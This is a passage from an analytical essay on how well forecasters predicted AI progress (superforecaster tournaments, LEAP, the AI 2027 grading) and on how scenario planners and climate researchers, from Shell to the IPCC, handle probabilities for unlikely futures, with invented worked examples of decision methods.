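The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

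Four of the forecasting questions concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
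|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each figure is the chance a group gave to a result at least that good, a figure below 10 percent means the result was above the group's 80 percent range, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Three of the four results were above the superforecasters' range. Only the Olympiad result was above the experts' range, and only slightly. With 90 percent ranges, only the Olympiad result would have fallen outside, and only for the superforecasters.

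How strongly these results count against the superforecasters depends on how correlated the four outcomes were. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters gave all four together a chance of about one in 32,000, and the experts about one in 500. In that case the superforecasters' weights were almost certainly too low. If all four depended on a single trend, their combined chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3 percent (about one in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The superforecasters may then just have been unlucky. The truth is presumably in between, and the results favour the experts' weights on either assumption, by a factor of about 65 if the outcomes were independent and 4 if they depended on a single trend.

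Across all 38 questions in the tournament, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, because progress was not fast in every field. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The Olympiad result alone therefore doesn't show that fast scenarios in general deserve more weight.

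Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to quantities that changed slowly and partly to the many unlikely events that did not happen, as forecast. This is weak support for the low probabilities given to unlikely events, because a rule that ignores rare events looks accurate until one occurs.

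AI results have occasionally fallen short of forecasts too, even on MATH. For one date in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the community's forecast ran from 70.7 to 79.5 percent, and the result was 69.6 percent. This was an ordinary miss, since half of all results should fall outside such a range.

### Inside or outside the range

LEAP's more recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. The panel predicted scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecasts were low, but the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,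 puts the best score at 53 percent by the end of 2025.

The panel's question was about hard problems, while Todd gives the 53 percent for LiveCodeBench Pro without mentioning difficulty, and a score on one set of problems cannot show whether a forecast about another was right. The 60 percent figure also describes how much people disagreed, not how uncertain each of them was. A superforecaster with a median of 20 percent might still have given a score above 50 percent a one in ten chance.

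Todd, a LEAP panelist, checked five of his forecasts against his own intervals. Some of these questions don't resolve until the end of 2026 or later, so part of the last column is provisional.

| Question | Todd's central forecast | Result so far | Inside his interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | No |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | No |
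| Longest software task at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 | On track |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 | Yes |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, by his estimate |

If these were 80 percent intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, so the number of misses is weak evidence of poor calibration. The size of the FrontierMath miss is more worrying, especially since Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel.

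Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. If the old trend implies a score of 20 percent, the new one implies 90 percent, and each is equally likely, the halfway forecast is 55 percent. A range of 45 to 65 percent around that forecast excludes both of the outcomes the forecaster considers likely. Todd's intervals may not have gone wrong in exactly this way, and he adds that he gave too little weight to a further acceleration.

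The forecasts of the longest software task that AI can complete with 80 percent success are still unresolved. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, compared with 1.5 hours at the time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The Mythos preview reached about three hours almost at once, matching the public's median and falling slightly short of the other two with more than half the year left. The final figure will probably be above all three medians. It is less clear whether it will fall outside the panelists' ranges, and Todd's range, about 5 to 9 hours, is wide. The superforecasters were also no longer the cautious group, as they expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts did.

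The biggest surprise has been in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, though mathematicians have yet to validate the solution. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, and he calls his estimate "woefully off". One event can't establish that, because things with a 7 percent chance sometimes happen. His FrontierMath miss makes it more plausible, but that miss came from the same burst of progress in mathematics, so it is hardly independent evidence.

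Forecasters who have just been surprised are also more likely to write about it than those whose results fell within their predicted ranges. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster at METR, revised a forecast for software tasks within weeks of making it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is less prone to this problem because its author chose ten tasks in advance, giving AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance for each of the other five. If these estimates are well calibrated, AI should be expected to do one of the five less likely tasks, and two or more successes would be unremarkable.

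### Measuring progress against AI 2027

AI 2027 predicted very fast progress, so its forecasts can be checked for overestimates. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing how quickly each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

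The overall figure of 65 percent of the predicted pace comes from giving each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent, but seven of the 15 were about computing power.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, since removing low scores raises an average. The update also records misses that the percentage doesn't capture. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort, but it had not done so, and the survey used to track public attention to AI showed no increase.

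AI progress has been slower than AI 2027 described, as at least one of its authors expected when he called it an 80th percentile fast scenario. This does not refute fast scenarios in general, because AI 2027 is only one of them. Progress at 80 percent of that pace is still very fast, and a forecaster who gave such progress a 5 percent chance in early 2025 now has good reason to think her estimate was too low.

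In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were surprised by how much AI was speeding up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. They calculate that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7, which happens five months later in AI 2027. Less than three months before the update, the most aggressive of their own model forecasts had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

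The surprising result depends on an uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and at 1.3, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. AI's effect on the speed of research was also among the measures furthest behind AI 2027 in both earlier gradings. If a closely related quantity was five months ahead by November, either things changed very quickly or one of the measurements is poor.

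The authors now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They pushed their expected dates later during 2025 but have since moved them earlier. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such AI in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Those people would be neglecting slower outcomes, just as others neglected faster ones.

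### Wrong weights and wrong consequences

A forecaster can underestimate AI's effects by giving rapid progress too little weight or by misjudging what a given amount of progress would do. These errors are unusually easy to tell apart in the 2025 results. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo describe, forecasters expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81 percent. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. If they had expected slow technical progress, their benchmark forecasts should have been too low as well. This evidence suggests that they mostly misjudged how much customers would pay for the AI they got.

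AI capabilities have advanced faster than most forecasters predicted. But most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP and employment by now, and Todd notes that these have not appeared. This is compatible both with economists having given rapid progress too little weight and with benchmarks being a poor guide to economic usefulness. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow gains on them.

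Suppose an economist assigns rapid AI progress a 14 percent probability, then sees benchmark results that are three times as likely under rapid progress as otherwise. Her odds triple from 0.16 to 0.49, which raises her probability to 33 percent. If she uses the median conditional forecasts from the economists' survey, her growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 rises only from 2.47 to 2.65 percent. Mathematics benchmarks cannot test the forecast of 3.3 percent growth under rapid progress. One year of unremarkable GDP figures cannot test it either, because it covers five years, and the survey's longer-term forecast runs to 2049.

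Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between the 2022 participants' accuracy on resolved short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

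## What scenario planners and climate researchers learned about assigning probabilities

When nobody can check a probability, some planners and researchers choose not to assign one. Royal Dutch Shell, which made scenario planning famous in business, did this in the 1970s, and many planners still do. Climate researchers did the same in 2000, when they published 40 scenarios of future emissions without saying how likely any of them was. How people then used those scenarios is some of the best evidence on whether leaving out probabilities keeps people considering unlikely futures.

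### Shell's case against probabilities

Scenario planning began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn of RAND, who wrote hypothetical paths to nuclear war to show the US Air Force that events could unfold in many ways. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes how two companies adapted the idea. General Electric's planners gave rough probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market, while Shell's planners, under Pierre Wack, described two futures for the oil industry without assigning probabilities. Peter Schwartz, who learned the method at Shell and at a consultancy, helped spread Shell's approach and wrote the most popular book about it.

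Wack thought companies relied too much on statistical forecasts. If scenarios came with probabilities, managers would treat them as forecasts too and plan for the most likely one. Planners in his tradition therefore ask managers to treat all the scenarios as equally likely and to prepare for each. They add that the least likely scenario sometimes holds the greatest threat or opportunity.

Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* reports an account by Michael Jefferson, once Shell's chief economist, of what happened when participants saw probabilities. They focused on the numbers and lost interest in examining futures that seemed improbable but could have done great damage. The laboratory experiments give this worry some support, since people considered more possibilities when nobody first asked them which was most likely. But they also did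 better after writing down a probability for every possibility, so the problem may be singling out one possibility as the most likely, rather than using numbers.

Treating scenarios as equally likely is still a way of weighting them. The forecaster who gave slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent had an implied forecast of 9 percent for high unemployment. Giving each scenario a probability of one-third, with the same conditional forecasts, raises that to 22 percent. A planner can reasonably tell managers to spend equal time on each scenario, but that doesn't give them a reason to spend equal money on each.

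According to Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Shell's planners also had a more fundamental reason for rejecting probabilities, which is that they assume a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Over several decades, somebody will invent or do something that nobody listed. Planners in this tradition ask only whether a scenario is plausible. Millett reports that, in these planners' experience, teams can usually agree on plausibility but rarely on probabilities. Agreement may come easily because "plausible" is vague. *Understanding “plausibility”* notes that there is no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it.

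### Shackle's theory of potential surprise

Derbyshire argues that planners who prefer plausibility can justify that preference with a theory the economist G. L. S. Shackle developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Shackle later wrote to Jefferson of the "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios. He measured disbelief instead of belief. For each outcome, a decision-maker asks how surprised she would be if it happened while she still saw the world as she does now. The scale runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum for one that seems impossible.

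For example, an electricity company might have to decide whether to build a power station for AI data centres or wait. Its planner lists the possible outcomes of each strategy, rates how surprising each outcome would be, and estimates the gain or loss. For each strategy, she then finds the gain and the loss that most attract her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. Shackle called these the focus outcomes. She compares only these pairs and chooses the strategy whose pair she prefers.

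The numbers in the table are invented. As a simple rule, an outcome's pull on her attention is its size in billions of pounds multiplied by (1 − surprise rating/10).

| Demand from data centres | Surprise (0–10) | Result of building | Pull | Result of waiting | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 0 | −£2bn | 2.0 | +£0.5bn | 0.5 |
| Grows moderately | 0 | +£1bn | 1.0 | −£0.5bn | 0.5 |
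| Grows very fast | 4 | +£8bn | 4.8 | −£1.5bn | 0.9 |
| Collapses | 7 | −£5bn | 1.5 | +£1bn | 0.3 |

If the company builds, the focus outcomes are a gain of £8 billion and a loss of £2 billion. If it waits, they are a gain of £0.5 billion and a loss of £1.5 billion. A planner who would risk losing another £0.5 billion for a chance at the larger gain will build. The boom dominates her decision even though she finds it somewhat surprising. For this reason, Derbyshire thinks the theory suits a method that concentrates on extreme but plausible futures.

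Shackle's main complaint about probabilities was that they have to add up to 1. Suppose the planner realises that the government might ration electricity. If she had assigned probabilities to her four outcomes, she would have to lower at least one of them to give rationing a probability above zero. Shackle thought this was wrong, because thinking of a new outcome doesn't make the old ones less possible. On his scale, she gives rationing a surprise rating of 5 and leaves the other ratings unchanged.

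A defender of probabilities can reply that the forecaster should have kept, say, 10 percent for a catch-all and taken the new outcome's probability from that. Derbyshire reports that Shackle dismissed the catch-all as merely an admission that the list is incomplete. But that admission seems useful, and by giving a number the forecaster at least shows how incomplete she thinks the list is. Still, Shackle was right that she has no good way to choose the number.

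Under the theory, an unlikely outcome can also have no effect on a decision. In the example, the possible loss of £5 billion is left out because the ordinary loss of £2 billion draws more attention. The theory also cannot distinguish between outcomes that would surprise nobody. Suppose one person bets £1 at even odds that a die will land on six, and another bets that it won't. Neither result would be a surprise, so both bets have the same focus outcomes, a gain of £1 and a loss of £1, even though the second bet wins five times as often.

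Shackle would have excluded the die because people can roll it repeatedly. He designed the theory for what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances so much that nobody will ever face the same choice again. Derbyshire's example is Shell's decision to cut its capacity ahead of the oil crises of the 1970s. Shell could not repeat that decision to find out how often it would succeed.

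This is a good argument against probabilities meant as frequencies in repeated trials, but it is weaker against degrees of belief, because researchers can score a forecaster across many unrelated one-off events. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, describe one such test, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts on the political and economic future of about 60 countries. The experts usually did no better than simple statistical models, so experts who give probabilities do not have a strong record.

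Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde make a subtler objection, that a probability does not show how much evidence supports it. In their example, Miss Julie gives each player in three tennis matches a 50 percent chance of winning. She knows everything about the players in the first match and nothing about those in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. Many people would bet on the first match and refuse to bet on the other two. Derbyshire and colleagues propose that planners rank uncertainties by what the economist John Maynard Keynes called evidential weight, roughly the amount of relevant evidence.

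Miss Julie could express much of this difference by saying how far one new fact would move her estimate. Learning which player is the professional would move it from 50 percent to nearly 0 or 100 in the third match, while one more old result would hardly change it in the first. But surveys seldom include this question, so a 14 percent weight on rapid AI progress looks the same whether it comes from years of study or a guess.

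### What happens when the authors give no weights

Millett reports the opposite problem to Shell's. In his experience, planning teams and executives given scenarios without probabilities drift towards those they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. Assigning probabilities forces them to examine likely futures they would prefer to ignore, and to explain the assumptions behind their judgements so that others can criticise them.

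Jefferson worried that managers ignore a future because it is improbable, while Millett worried that they ignore one because it is unwelcome. Both problems could be real, and managers could ignore an unlikely catastrophe for either reason. Millett thinks probabilities help if a team has the time and money for the analysis and is comfortable with numbers, but that some companies will do better with Wack's method.

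Millett spent much of his career on a method called cross-impact analysis, which two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND devised. It accounts for how uncertain events affect one another. In the version used by Battelle, the research institute where he worked, a team lists up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes by a target year. The team gives each outcome a starting probability, then judges how much each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. A program uses these judgements to work out which outcomes occur together, and ranks the resulting scenarios by how often they come up.

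An example with two factors shows why the interactions matter. Suppose a team gives rapid AI progress a 20 percent chance and a shortage of electricity a 40 percent chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 percent. But the team thinks rapid progress has only a 5 percent chance if there is a shortage and a 30 percent chance otherwise. The overall chance of rapid progress is still 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 20 percent, but the chance of rapid progress with a shortage falls from 8 to 2 percent, and the chance of rapid progress with ample electricity rises from 12 to 18 percent.

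Twenty-four factors with only two outcomes each produce almost 17 million combinations, far too many to weigh individually. They form only 276 pairs, which a patient team can work through, but looking at pairs can miss effects that appear only when three factors combine. Millett's evidence for the method is mostly his own experience of at least 100 projects, many of which used software whose development he had managed. That experience makes him well informed about how clients behave, but he doesn't report whether the probabilities proved accurate.

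### Unlikely futures that the usual method leaves out

In the most common form of scenario planning, a team picks two important and very uncertain factors, chooses a high and a low value for each that are extreme but plausible, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde give the example of a company that mines metals for electric-car batteries. Its factors are annual car sales, at 20 million or 100 million, and the Bank of England's interest rate, at −2 or 15 percent. All four scenarios combine two extremes, so none of them includes sales of 60 million with a 4 percent interest rate.

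The list can leave out an extreme outcome. For example, a cheap battery that needs none of the company's metals could ruin the company at any interest rate. Wright and Goodwin point out that choosing a different pair of factors might have produced quite different scenarios.

Another convention deliberately excludes unlikely futures. Some guides to the method, including Schwartz's, advise planners to choose scenarios with roughly similar probabilities so that managers don't dismiss any of them. If a team has three scenarios that cover every possibility, and none can be more than ten times as likely as another, the lowest possible weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 10 + 10), or 4.8 percent. A catastrophe with a 2 percent chance can't have its own scenario and has to be part of a broader one. Even planners who reject probabilities need rough ones to choose scenarios by this rule.

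Wright and Goodwin propose working backwards to find what the grid misses. A team starts with the organisation's objectives, such as profit, and estimates the best and worst results the organisation could have. It then makes both more extreme and asks what circumstances could produce them. The team keeps extending the range until nobody can think of a plausible answer. For instance, a team whose scenarios have economic growth between −1 and 4 percent would have to ask what could cause growth of 8 percent, then 15. Wright and Goodwin suggest telling participants to imagine that the extreme result has already happened, because people in an earlier experiment thought of more causes that way.

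This procedure may still miss events that have no visible chain of causes leading from the present. Participants in exercises that one of the authors ran for a UK defence company sometimes proposed meteor strikes and alien invasions, which don't fit the usual method. Wright and Goodwin propose listing natural disasters, malicious rumours and other surprises separately, then filtering the list by likelihood and impact. They accept that no organisation can prepare for everything, and recommend keeping operations flexible, diversified and insured instead.

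Goodwin and Wright's later paper, *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, finds fundamental weaknesses in every method it reviews, including expert judgement, statistical models, prediction markets and scenario planning. Past data rarely contain the extreme event in question, so a model fitted to them can be wildly wrong. Under the usual assumption that changes in share prices follow a normal distribution, the October 1987 stock market crash was 20 standard deviations from the mean, which should practically never happen. Goodwin and Wright recommend either protecting an organisation against bad surprises while leaving it able to profit from good ones, or appointing people to challenge its assumptions.

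### Do scenario exercises change decisions?

Both sides of this dispute make claims about how managers behave, but researchers have seldom measured it. Planners still cite Wack's two 1985 articles about Shell as evidence that scenarios work. In another well-known story, Shell's planners in the 1980s considered the collapse of the Soviet Union without thinking it especially likely. According to Schwartz, Shell therefore invested in fewer oil wells and spent more on cutting extraction costs, so that its wells would stay profitable if prices fell.

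Planners hope for this kind of effect, in which an unlikely scenario changes an investment without anyone expecting it to happen. But people retell Shell's successes because they were successes, and companies that prepared for something that never happened have less reason to publish. Comparing companies that use scenarios with companies that don't is little better than relying on these stories. A 1981 survey found that the users were larger, planned further ahead and needed more capital, so they might have made different decisions anyway.

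Wright and Goodwin note that studies of devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view, have mostly measured how valuable people thought it was, not whether their forecasts improved. A better test of scenario weights would randomly assign similar teams to read the same scenarios with or without probabilities, then compare how much each team spent preparing for the least likely one. On Jefferson's account, the teams without probabilities would spend more, while on Millett's, that would depend on whether they liked the scenario.

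### Emissions scenarios without likelihoods

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, published 40 emissions scenarios. Modellers had produced them using six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about population, technology and economic growth. The IPCC said it was not possible to assign likelihoods to the scenarios. When it used them to project warming between 1990 and 2100, it gave a range of 1.4 to 5.8°C but did not indicate where in that range warming would probably fall.

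The dispute reached the journal *Nature* within months. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that we must assess how likely global warming is before we can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

Fifteen days after that reply, Wigley and Raper published the missing probabilities in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They quoted the IPCC's statement that no scenario was the most likely, and therefore assumed that the 35 scenarios they used were all equally likely. They combined each scenario with 25 values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and five values for each of three other uncertain factors, which took 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They found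 a 90 percent chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C, and a 0.6 percent chance of more than 5.8°C.

Their assumption doesn't follow from the statement they quoted, because declining to say which scenario is most likely is different from saying that all are equally likely. The assumption also makes the results depend on how many scenarios the modellers happened to write, as with lists of AI scenarios. If three of the 35 had very high emissions, writing three more like them would raise the combined weight of such scenarios from 8.6 to 15.8 percent.

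Wigley and Raper said that the assumption needed further investigation, and that the highest emissions might be less likely than they had assumed because governments would probably act against the air pollution involved. They also left out sudden climate surprises, which would widen the range. Their 0.6 percent estimate therefore has known gaps, but readers given only the range could not have known whether the chance of 5.8°C was one in 200 or one in five.

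Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues describe the argument that if experts decline to give probabilities, decision-makers will make their own politically motivated estimates. They reply, in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), that decision-makers tend to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their values. That may well be true, but an expert's published probability gives opponents something definite to dispute.

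### How an extreme case became the expected one

Climate researchers' next set of scenarios had four pathways, named after how much extra heat, in watts per square metre, greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. In their 2014 presentation *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, Van Vuuren and Riahi place the highest pathway, RCP8.5, on the high side of the published range and note that it assumes a population of 12 billion and a shift towards coal.

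Many studies nevertheless used RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect without new climate policies. In a 2020 *Nature* comment, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading and urged their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway, arguing that it closely matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and remained useful for assessing risks up to mid-century. The two sides were partly discussing different periods, since a pathway can match emissions for decades and still require an implausible amount of coal by 2100.

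Van Vuuren and other modellers judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 to be implausible when designing the newest scenarios for the next round of international climate simulations. They cite cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions, and their new high case is lower. In effect, they give the old pathway a very small weight, though they don't put a number on it.

The change doesn't mean researchers were wrong to use RCP8.5 at first. Some of the policies that lowered emissions may exist because people took the high case seriously. Extreme warming also remains possible even if the highest plausible emissions are now lower. Wigley and Raper found that uncertainty about the climate's response matters about as much as uncertainty about emissions, and van Vuuren and Riahi list feedbacks, such as thawing tundra and the death of the Amazon forest, that could add to the warming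 from any emissions pathway. A planner who drops the high-emissions scenario would therefore be wrong to stop considering very high temperatures.

Van Vuuren and Riahi use the example of an asteroid to argue for assigning probabilities. Knowing that an asteroid could destroy the Earth is useful only if one also knows whether the chance is one in a billion. Without that figure, one reader may panic and another may ignore the warning, though both have read it correctly. Readers of AI 2027 who treated its fast timeline as the authors' central forecast had a similar problem, as do readers of the OECD's AI scenarios, which have no probabilities attached.

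### Probabilities within a story

Van Vuuren and Riahi also explain why climate researchers found weights so hard to assign. Physical systems will follow the same laws as in the past, but emissions depend on what people decide, including people who read the scenarios. If researchers announced an 80 percent chance of high emissions and governments responded with strict policies, the announcement would have helped make the estimate wrong. AI forecasters who estimate the chance of a catastrophe have the same difficulty.

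Their solution is to use stories for the choices and assign probabilities to everything else. In an earlier study they describe, researchers took the stories behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios, estimated a range for each uncertain input within each story, and ran a model 500 times with values from those ranges. Within a story, the 90 percent range of emissions was about 40 percent around the central value, and three of the four stories overlapped strongly. People who compared only the central values would have overestimated how much the choice of story mattered.

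Scenario planners disagree about whether to judge scenarios by plausibility or probability. Derbyshire describes an analysis by Ramírez and Selin, who trace the dispute to three cultural divides: between people who prefer numbers and people who prefer stories, between those who want to come close to prediction and those who think it impossible, and between those who see scenario planning as a science and those who see it as an art. Ramírez and Selin argue that planners don't have to choose between plausibility and probability, and want them to try more combinations of the two. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports on one attempt to combine them, in which researchers describe several alternative futures and use probability forecasts of possible events to help policymakers decide what to prepare for first.

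Conditional probabilities, which describe what to expect under each policy, are often what a government needs. They don't help a company or foreign government that has no influence over the policy and needs to know how likely that policy is.

### Choosing a policy without agreed weights

Lempert and colleagues advocate robust decision making, which starts from the available policies instead of a forecast. They intend it for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. A computer generates many plausible futures and calculates how each policy would perform in each one. Analysts look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them, then for the futures in which those policies fail, and finally for cheap additions that would protect against the failures.

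Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for job losses from AI. It could do nothing, set up a modest scheme that it can expand quickly, or pay for a full programme now. The table gives invented total costs, including damage, in billions of pounds. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is how much more the policy costs than the best policy for that scenario.

| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
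|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 (0) | 3 (0) | 40 (30) | 30 |
| Expandable scheme | 2 (2) | 4 (1) | 15 (5) | 5 |
| Full programme | 10 (10) | 10 (7) | 10 (0) | 10 |

In each scenario, some other policy does better than the expandable scheme, so the scheme is the best choice only if nobody knows which scenario will occur. But it never costs over £5 billion more than the best alternative. It also has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of rapid progress is between about 8 and 54 percent, however the remaining probability is split between slow and moderate progress. A minister who puts rapid progress at 10 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can therefore agree on the policy.

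Lempert and colleagues use probabilities in much the same way, at the end of the analysis instead of the beginning. Their climate example shows how likely severe damage and a highly variable climate would have to be before a government should switch from a robust policy to another. People can more easily judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold than agree on its exact value, especially if the threshold is far from most of their estimates.

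The method still depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add a fourth scenario, in which AI causes far more disruption and the cost is £200 billion with no preparation, £150 billion with the expandable scheme and £40 billion with the full programme. The largest regret is now £160 billion for no preparation and £110 billion for the expandable scheme, but still £10 billion for the full programme. A government that minimises its largest regret would switch to the full programme, even if the new scenario had a one in a million chance. If the government instead minimised expected cost, scaling down the earlier weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent to make room for the new scenario, it would choose the full programme only if that scenario's chance were above about 5 percent.

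Someone must therefore decide whether the fourth scenario is likely enough to include. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts make subjective choices about models, ranges and policies, and say that critics should ask which plausible futures the analysts have left out. They also accept that ordinary probability forecasts are probably more useful when the science is well understood or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. The government in the example could avoid comparing probabilities only because it happened to have a cheap scheme that it could expand.

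## Methods for eliciting weights that keep unlikely outcomes represented

A government with no cheap fallback scheme has to decide how likely each scenario is, and the probabilities it collects will depend on how it asks for them. Some questions make unlikely outcomes easy to forget, while others draw so much attention to them that people give them too much weight.

### Building the list of scenarios

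A trajectory can't drop off the list if the categories cover every possible result. Organisers can achieve this by replacing descriptions with thresholds on one measurable quantity. Karger and colleagues include several such quantities in their scenario descriptions, including the length of freelance software job that AI can do. An organiser could divide the scenarios by that length and might ask for the longest jobs, measured in an experienced person's working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate at the end of 2030. The categories could be less than a day, a day to a week, a week to two months, two months to a year, and more than a year.

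With five categories based on a single test, forecasters who expect AI to stall and those who expect it to go far beyond rapid progress each have a category that fits, so nobody has to look for the closest match. But one measure leaves out a lot. This one does not cover robots, and adding three levels of robot ability would turn the five categories into 15, each needing a weight and a conditional forecast. Asking about robots only where the downstream forecast depends on them would take less work. Organisers also need to name a substitute measure in case nobody is still running the test in 2030.

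The top category has no upper limit, so respondents may picture only its milder cases, as they may with LEAP's rapid scenario. Organisers could ask respondents how they would divide the category's weight between AI that can barely manage a 13-month job and AI that can do everything a software company does.

Scenario sets built from stories can't cover every outcome, so they need a catch-all. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people will give it too little weight. One remedy is to ask for weights in two rounds. In the first, everyone who gives the catch-all any weight writes down what they have in mind. The organisers then turn any future that several people mentioned into a named scenario, keep a catch-all for the rest, and ask everyone for new weights. This doubles the work, and some of the extra weight those futures receive will come simply from naming them.

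Respondents still can't say much about what would happen in the catch-all scenario, so organisers can publish the overall forecast as a range whose width equals the catch-all's weight, instead of making respondents guess.

To find out how much the list itself affects the weights, organisers can randomly give different lists to different people. One group might see slow, moderate and rapid progress, and another might see slow, moderate and four versions of rapid. In the model of partition dependence used earlier, let d be how far people move from their own belief about rapid progress, p, towards its equal share on their list, e. They report

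r = (1 − d) × p + d × e.

Two groups give two equations, which is enough to find d and p. The equal share is 1/3 on the short list and 4/6 on the long one. If the first group gives rapid progress 18 percent on average and the second gives it 28 percent, then

d = (0.28 − 0.18) ÷ (0.667 − 0.333) = 0.30

p = (0.18 − 0.30 × 0.333) ÷ 0.70 = 0.114,

so the respondents' underlying belief is about 11 percent, lower than either group's answer.

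I wouldn't be right to lean on that 11 percent, though, without

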